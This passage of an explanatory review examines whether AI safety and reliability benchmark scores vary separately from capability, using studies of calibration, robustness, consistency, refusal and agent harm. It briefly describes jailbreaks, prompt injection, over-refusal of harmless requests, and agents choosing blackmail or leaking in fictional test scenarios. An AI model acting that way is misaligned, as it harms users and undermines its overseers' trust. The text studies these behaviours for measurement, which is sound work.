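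Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the score into two parts. The first is the squared calibration error, which is zero for both models. The second is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. This average shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. They recommend comparing models only on the first part, whose square root is the RMS calibration error.

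However, the second part depends on how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as well as on accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy that stated 100% confidence on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one would have a Brier score of zero. It would be far more useful than an equally accurate model that always states 60%, yet both have a calibration error of zero. An analyst who uses calibration error to remove the effect of accuracy therefore needs a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

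The choice of metric had a similar effect in Wang and colleagues' audit. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they audited, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls safe, correlated with MMLU at 0.16. Neither metric is enough on its own. A model that calls everything safe gets perfect specificity, and one that calls everything unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

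An agent can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safer than one that succeeds. If stronger models refuse more often but are also better at the tasks they attempt, the two effects can cancel out and leave the score almost uncorrelated with capability. Reporting refusals and failed attempts separately would show whether this has happened.

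### Partial correlation

The capabilities correlation describes how closely one measure follows capability. Partial correlation addresses a different question, whether two measures still agree once capability is taken into account. If x and y are two reliability measures and z is the capability score, it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

If two measures correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22, so most of their agreement came from capability.

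Wang and colleagues used a rank-based adjustment for capability, which they measured as the average of standardized MMLU and GPQA scores. Across 19 models, AgentHarm safety still correlated at 0.72 after this adjustment with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Resampling the developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Agreement between two different tests is much better evidence of a separate property than one test's low correlation with capability. But the property is narrow, because both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests.

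None of the safety scores had a clear partial correlation with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. Wang and colleagues do not take this as proof of independence, because with 18 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

Noise in the capability score causes the opposite error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the correlation between sales and deaths. Adjusting instead for people's rough ratings of the heat leaves a correlation of 0.33, so ice cream sales seem to predict pool deaths even on equally hot days. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs.

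The same could happen with AI models. Suppose two safety measures each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the capability score correlates at 0.9 with true capability, the partial correlation is 0.25 instead of zero. With 26 models, this would usually be dismissed as chance, but with several hundred it would look like firm evidence of a separate safety dimension. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that estimate the noise explicitly.

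A capability score can also be precise but too narrow. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning in single answers, so adjusting for them does not remove any differences in planning or tool use. Noise in the knowledge score is unlikely to explain the AgentHarm result, however, because jailbreak resistance had almost no correlation with that score even before adjustment (0.08).

The result also depends on which differences the adjustment removes. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, and across the 100 combinations, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. After it removed the average of each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, so a model was no safer in the languages it handled unusually well. The adjusted correlation can't show whether capable models are safer than weak ones, because removing each model's average also removes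 that comparison.

A partial correlation also cannot show why capability and safety are related. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out, using the example of energy intake, sodium and blood pressure, that the same test applies whether the third variable causes both of the others or lies on the path between them. If greater capability helps a model learn from safety training, adjusting for capability removes a real part of its safety from the measure.

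### Distance from the capability trend

Another approach is to fit a trend of reliability against capability and score each model by how far it lies above the line. Researchers in image classification developed this idea for robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up on images that differ from its training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compared 204 models on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and its variants. Every standard model was less accurate on ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original test with new images, but a linear fit on the standard models' original accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly.

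They call a model's distance above such a line its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy predicted from the original test.

The prediction comes from standard models with no special robustness training. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that researchers fit the line to the logits of both accuracies. Subtracting the prediction matters because a model's accuracy on the new images depends partly on its general accuracy. Judged by the new images alone, a model that scored 90% on the original test and 76% on the new one would seem more robust than a model that scored 80% and 75%, even though the first lost 14 points and the second lost 5.

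A model can move above the line without becoming more accurate on the new images. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighboring video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. Accuracy on ordinary images had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the test. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to raise both effective robustness and actual accuracy on the new images.

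An analyst could fit a similar line for language models by regressing a reliability measure on the capability score. Choosing the baseline models would be hard because nearly all released chat models have had some safety training. The residuals, like later components, are uncorrelated with capability by construction, so their lack of correlation is not evidence of independence.

Noise makes up a larger part of the residual than of the original score. If capability explains 50% of the variance in a reliability measure and noise explains 30%, noise accounts for 60% of what remains after removing the capability trend. To test whether the residual is more than noise, researchers can check whether models that lie above the trend line on one set of tasks also lie above it on another.

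### Changing the training and holding capability fixed

Unlike comparisons of released models, an experiment can show whether reliability changes separately from capability. A researcher can train several copies of one model, some with a method meant to improve reliability and some without it, then test all of them for both. If reliability rises with the method and capability stays the same, the method has changed reliability separately.

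A claim that capability stays the same needs a margin that the researcher sets in advance. On a test with 500 questions and accuracy around 80%, the difference between two copies of a model has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their errors are independent, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The capability tests also have to cover the likely side effects. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will look safer without losing any points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them.

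In image classification, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set, with the same mix of images, leaves effective robustness unchanged. More training data of the same kind therefore does not lift a model above the trend. Taori and colleagues' data show the same pattern, though they found that more varied data sometimes did lift a model above it. A similar experiment on language models would vary the amount of pretraining and the kind of reliability training independently, to see which one changes each score.

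Ren and colleagues observe that researchers who test safety methods often agree to hold the model constant, but that later work tends to drop such rules. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error, because a developer cannot improve them just by switching to a stronger model.

### Uncorrelated is not the same as separately improvable

Companies choosing between released models need to know how reliability and capability vary among them, while developers need to know whether they can improve one without the other. These two questions can have different answers, as an example with five imaginary models shows.

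| Capability score | Safety on test A | Hours of safety training | Safety on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 90% | 1 | 58% |
| −1 | 75% | 2 | 66% |
| 0 | 70% | 3 | 74% |
| 1 | 75% | 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 5 | 90% |

Suppose that safety on test A depends only on capability. Weak models are safe because they fail at harmful tasks, strong models are safe because they recognize and refuse them, and the models in between are the least safe. The correlation between safety and capability can then be zero, even though no developer can change a model's safety on this test without changing its capability. Plotting safety against capability would show the U-shaped relationship.

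A model's safety score on test B depends only on its hours of safety training. Four more hours would raise the weakest model's score from 58% to 90% without changing its capability. But developers happen to give stronger models more hours of safety training, so the score's correlation with capability is 1, and the test looks like a clear case of safetywashing.

The two questions can have different answers in real data too. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models with base models, the average calibration error was 11.5% higher in the chat models, but its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups. Fine-tuning seems to have worsened calibration without making it strongly correlated with capability, although the comparison used existing models and was not a controlled experiment. A correlation can also change because developers change how they decide on the amount of safety training.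 If the five developers in the table chose their hours of safety training at random, safety on test B would on average be uncorrelated with capability, even though the training would have the same effect as before.

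## Which reliability and safety measures vary separately from capability?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues published the first broad survey of how safety benchmarks relate to general capability. They tested 26 chat models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen, the smallest with half a billion parameters. The survey predates models trained to reason at length. The table shows how each benchmark correlates with the capability score. Higher safety scores mean safer models.

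| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
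| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 (with MMLU accuracy) |
| | Brier score | 0.96 (with MMLU accuracy) |
| Altered or adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP (three subjects) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely track capability. GPQA and QuALITY are included because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that can answer questions their supervisors can't. Both are ordinary question-answering tests, so their high correlations with capability are unsurprising.

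Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate more strongly with capability than tests of behavior do. ETHICS tests knowledge by checking whether a model recognizes moral considerations. Two of the behavior tests are MACHIAVELLI, which scores how an agent acts in text adventure games, and a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model repeats the answer a user seems to want. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring a test's correlation with capability.

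WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and models that know less score as safer. Its safety scores have correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 with capability, so it works much like a capability benchmark with the sign reversed.

Calibration error, the three bias tests and resistance to jailbreaks are better candidates for measures that vary separately from capability. But calibration error's correlation of 0.20 with capability comes from only 26 models, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.55.

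### Twelve measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve measures designed to be independent of accuracy. It takes four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Dimension | Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
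| | Actions (two measures) | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions and in their order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and prompts (three measures) | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
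| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The reliability and safety metrics factor out accuracy in several ways. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, the same as one that drops from 40% to 36%. Harm severity is measured only on tasks where the agent broke a rule, and resource consistency uses only successful runs. Outcome consistency compares the variance between runs with the largest variance possible.

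The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average score.

The predictability part of this score still depends on accuracy, because it consists only of the Brier measure. The two perfectly calibrated models from the earlier Brier example, with accuracies of 60% and 90%, would get predictability scores of 0.76 and 0.91. That difference alone would make the more accurate model's overall reliability score 0.05 higher.

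Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers. The researchers excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because they contain errors. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

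Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better task performance may not be enough to make agents dependable.

Two measures can rise at different speeds and still be perfectly correlated, so the slow gain in reliability does not show that it is independent of capability. Part of the lag is a ceiling effect, because most models already score close to 1 on robustness to faults and to changes in the environment, which together make up 22% of the overall score. The individual measures give more useful evidence than the overall score.

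### Calibration and knowing when to abstain

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. It also generally improves with model size. This seems to conflict with the low correlation between calibration and capability that Ren and colleagues found, though their models were older and answered exam questions instead of acting as agents.

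Other studies disagree in the same way. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested how well language models' confidence matches their factual knowledge and found that the largest models were the best calibrated. However, the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which larger models were better calibrated, but finds weaker gains from size when it measures how robust confidence estimates are to variations in language.

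Question difficulty could explain part of the link between overconfidence and capability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The same benchmark is easier for a stronger model, which could therefore be less overconfident on it without being any better at judging its own answers. Comparing models on questions that each gets right about equally often would reduce this problem.

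Developers' training choices probably matter too. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that Rabanser and colleagues found to be consistently underconfident on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Because two Anthropic models share this unusual error, it suggests a cause in how the company trains them.

*ConfidenceBench* compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally gave better Brier scores, as expected, since the Brier score rewards accuracy. But the most accurate model did not have the best score, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. A less accurate model can get a better score than a more accurate one only if its confidence is more informative.

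Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding when an agent should abstain or ask for help, because a perfectly calibrated agent may state the same confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved on both τ-bench and GAIA, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones.

Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks on which a model was least confident barely raised accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited modestly. These estimates are rough because there are only 26 tasks. If an agent failed six of them and its confidence was unrelated to whether it succeeded, its discrimination score would have a standard error of about 0.14 around the chance value of 0.5, counting each task once.

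*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) also separates discrimination from accuracy. Across five model configurations and three sets of questions, accuracy rose with size, but discrimination, the models' ability to rank their answers by confidence, stayed within a narrow band. The most accurate model never ranked first on discrimination, but this is weak evidence because random rankings of five models on three question sets would produce the same result about half the time. The narrow band is more informative, and it fits the lack of progress on GAIA.

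Discrimination therefore has a stronger claim than calibration to vary separately from capability. Both claims rest on small sets of models.

### Robustness to changed inputs

Robustness to altered text mostly follows capability in the survey by Ren and colleagues. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences to an older set of language tasks. These alterations make the tasks harder but don't change what they measure, since AdvGLUE correlates with capability at 0.66 and the unaltered tasks correlate at 0.62.

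Among image classifiers, ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.98 with accuracy on naturally occurring images that are hard to classify, but at −0.42 with accuracy on images that an attacker has deliberately altered. Ren and colleagues calculated the negative figure from models trained to resist such attacks, and this training often lowers accuracy on normal images. The negative correlation may therefore reflect how strongly developers applied the training.

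Among agents, robustness to reworded instructions is the measure that still distinguishes models. Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's small set of actions limits how far a misunderstanding can grow, while an agent on GAIA that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search.

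They also found that robustness generally improves with size, but their formula exaggerates this trend. Even if rewording had no real effect, chance would make accuracy on the reworded tasks slightly higher or lower. Because the formula caps scores at 1, only the decreases would affect the score. This lowers weak agents' scores more, because the same random error is a larger fraction of a low accuracy. With 130 independent runs under each condition, an agent with 30% accuracy would score about 0.92 on average, and an agent with 80% accuracy about 0.98. Leaving out the cap would remove most of this bias.

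This kind of robustness score also depends on which changes the researchers test. Agents that score near the maximum when researchers introduce faults or change data formats may still fail under the larger changes they would meet in use, such as a redesigned database. In the evidence so far, robustness to ordinary changes is more closely related to capability than calibration or consistency is.

### Consistency from run to run

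Consistency is the main exception to the trend with model size. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs on GAIA varied widely between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Part of the result could instead come from the formula for outcome consistency. The formula does, as intended, separate consistent agents from inconsistent ones with the same accuracy. At 80% accuracy, an agent that always succeeds on the same tasks scores 1, while one with an 80% chance on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 in the long run, or about 0.49 when estimated from five runs.

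But an agent's accuracy limits how inconsistent it can appear. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)².

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

An agent looks consistent if it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% accuracy can therefore become less consistent because it now solves some tasks only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues observe that some models with low accuracy fail consistently on GAIA's harder tasks.

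A fairer comparison would divide the average variance between runs, p(1 − p), by a(1 − a), the largest value it can have at that accuracy, and subtract the result from 1. In the long run, the two agents with 80% accuracy would then score 1 and 0, and the limits in the table would disappear. (An earlier version of the paper had a different error in its outcome-consistency calculation, which readers spotted and the researchers corrected.)

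Similarity of actions and variation in cost do not have this particular problem, and both suggest that inconsistency persists in capable agents. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever they could, so agents running at normal settings may be even less consistent.

Consistency thus plausibly varies separately from capability, but the evidence that it falls as models grow is weak. Adjusting outcome consistency for accuracy would be an easy check, since it needs only results from the existing runs.

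### Truthfulness

Researchers often use TruthfulQA to measure honesty, but its scores correlate strongly with capability (0.81). Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 even among base models, which developers have not trained to be truthful assistants. TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid popular misconceptions, and models that know more facts are better at this.

By contrast, scores on the sycophancy test correlate negatively with capability, at −0.67 among chat models and −0.66 among base models, because more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The two results are compatible because a model that can answer correctly can still give the answer the user wants. A single truthfulness score would combine knowledge, which improves with scale, and sycophancy, which got worse with scale in these models.

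In bias tests, a small change in the questions can produce the same split. The BBQ benchmark has questions about people in social situations. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell, but a biased model may choose a stereotype. Scores on these ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −0.37. When the passage does contain the answer, the questions test reading comprehension, and the correlation is 0.77.

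In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) confirmed that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

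TruthfulQA and BBQ accuracy are therefore not good evidence of a dimension separate from capability. Sycophancy tests and the ambiguous BBQ questions measure something other than knowledge, but more capable models tend to do worse on both.

### Refusing harmful requests

The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance varies across studies. Ren and colleagues found correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. When they added newer models, for a total of 41, the correlation was +0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The difference between Wang and colleagues' two correlations could be due to chance.

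In *XL-SafetyBench*, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and resistance to attack fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the averages for each model and language. Cultural sensitivity correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.84 before this adjustment and 0.23 after it.

Changes in safety training could explain the shift from negative to positive correlations. The earlier survey covered mostly open models from before mid-2024, some with little safety training. If developers now give their strongest models the most safety training, resistance will rise with capability even though capability does not cause it.

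A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated with each other at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Desai and colleagues found the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

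This pattern suggests that refusal benchmarks largely measure strictness, not the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Strictness can easily vary separately from capability because it is partly a policy choice. But strictness isn't the same as safety, so a buyer needs results from both kinds of test.

### Recognizing risks and resisting prompt injection

R-Judge's 571 records of agents' actions make it easier to measure a model's strictness separately from its ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring 20 models' judgments.

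| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (official score) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records caught) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity (safe records recognized) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so a model that calls everything unsafe gets 50%, no better than guessing. It reflects how well a model distinguishes safe from unsafe records, which improves with capability. Specificity also depends on how readily a model calls records unsafe, which seems to have little to do with capability.

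The low correlation for specificity is fragile. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, and the correlation fell to 0.16 only as the set grew to 20. The low figure does not depend on any one developer, since leaving out each in turn gives values between 0.04 and 0.32.

Prompt injection is a different risk, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Wang and colleagues tested it with 300 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. The scores they list for 18 models have a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the models' GPQA scores. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.67, so the results are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

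Invalid answers add to the uncertainty. Some models often produced output that the scoring program could not read, and Wang and colleagues excluded those cases from the main score. The share of valid output ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated with capability at 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attack in 32% of its valid answers. That figure would be 12% if its invalid answers counted as failures and 74% if they counted as successes.

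Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to use this second test of prompt injection as a check. It remains unclear whether resistance to prompt injection varies separately from capability.

### Harmful behavior by agents

Safety on AgentHarm's 44 harmful tasks has little relation to capability. Across the 18 models that Wang and colleagues list, safety scores correlate at only about 0.12 with GPQA scores. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the highest safety score, 0.89. A failed attempt counts as safe, so some of that score may reflect a lack of skill.

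Skill alone does not explain the ranking. After the adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with the jailbreak test, which does not require tool use. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate, which ignores how much of a task the agent completes, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.67.

Across 17 models, safer AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that the safer models were not simply refusing everything. The evidence is not conclusive, because in the larger studies, models that refused more harmful requests also strongly tended to refuse more harmless ones.

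Willingness to comply with harmful requests, which AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure, is the study's best-supported property separate from capability. The evidence is still somewhat fragile because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had been very safe, the adjusted correlation would be 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

Agents can also do harm without being asked. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios, and the more capable models tended to behave less safely (the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44). On ordinary customer-service tasks, capability correlated positively with success (+0.60).

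The negative relationship was less clear in newer models. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 that Wang and colleagues added. Across all 40 models it was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22, which is compatible with either no relationship or a moderately harmful one.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often agents choose harmful actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's Chatbot Arena rating. It concludes that safety is largely decoupled from general capability. The low correlation could reflect a curved relationship or a noisy test, but Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that capability predicts this behavior poorly.

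A model's developer predicted its safety scores better than its capability did. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.3 and o3-mini had similar capability scores, but they scored 0.19, 0.70 and 0.99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks. Wang and colleagues analyzed 33 models from seven developers. After they removed the effect of capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for more than half of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance.

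These differences might come from safety training or from agent skills that MMLU and GPQA do not measure. Either way, a company choosing between equally capable models could find large differences in safety.

### One reliability dimension or several?

If all of these properties reflected one underlying kind of reliability, their measures should correlate after an adjustment for capability. Wang and colleagues found little sign that they do. An apparent trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and AgentHarm safety in a sample of seven models disappeared in a sample of 18, where the correlation was only 0.02. Across slightly different sets of models, resistance to prompt injection correlated at 0.30 with specificity and at −0.33 with AgentHarm safety.

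They therefore do not infer a general safety factor. In a rank-based PCA of the three safety scores plus MMLU and GPQA, the first component explained 40.8% of the variance, and its eigenvalue of 2.04 was below the 2.18 that parallel analysis required. Even a higher eigenvalue would not have made it a safety factor, because MMLU and GPQA had the largest loadings and AgentHarm's loading had the opposite sign. In a PCA of the original scores, leaving out Meta's models reversed the sign of AgentHarm's loading.

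Parallel analysis could easily miss a weak factor with 18 models, so the study of 134 models by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is a better test. They estimated each model's ability on every benchmark from its answers to individual questions, then ran a factor analysis on those estimates. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

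Strictness correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but hardly at all with truthfulness (0.01). One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and the researchers say they cannot clearly choose between them.

The three factors also match the way the benchmarks are scored.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges the answer |
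| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A smaller specialized model scores the answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for particular phrases |

Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they fall into different groups. Do-Not-Answer is grouped with TruthfulQA, which is hard to explain by subject, while AdvBench is grouped with a health benchmark that is scored the same way. At least some of the separation between the groups could therefore come from the scoring.

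Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and tested whether subject or format better predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed. A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared subject. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly, and some pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks ranked models in opposite orders.

However, scoring cannot explain everything, because HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard rank models in nearly opposite orders even though both use a language model as judge. A model therefore cannot do well on both simply by being stricter. The opposite rankings appear in both large studies and are strong evidence against treating all safety benchmarks as measures of one quality.

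The measures of agent reliability diverge too. Calibration and compliance with rules have improved in recent models, while consistency has improved little and discrimination has improved on only one of two benchmarks. Averaging these into a single score hides which ones are improving. Which measures to average is also unsettled. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability and governability to the four dimensions and count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure.

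The evidence favors several partly separate properties over one reliability dimension. Willingness to comply with harmful requests has the most support as a separate property, because different tests of it agree after adjusting for capability. Discrimination and consistency are promising candidates but have not been tested in the same way. Knowledge-based truthfulness and robustness to ordinary changes in text mostly reflect capability.

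A broader reliability dimension could still exist among properties that researchers have rarely measured together. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, robustness and predictability on the same models, but 15 models from three companies are too few to show whether such a dimension exists. Even if the models were independent, a correlation between two of these measures would have to exceed about 0.51 to be distinguishable from zero.
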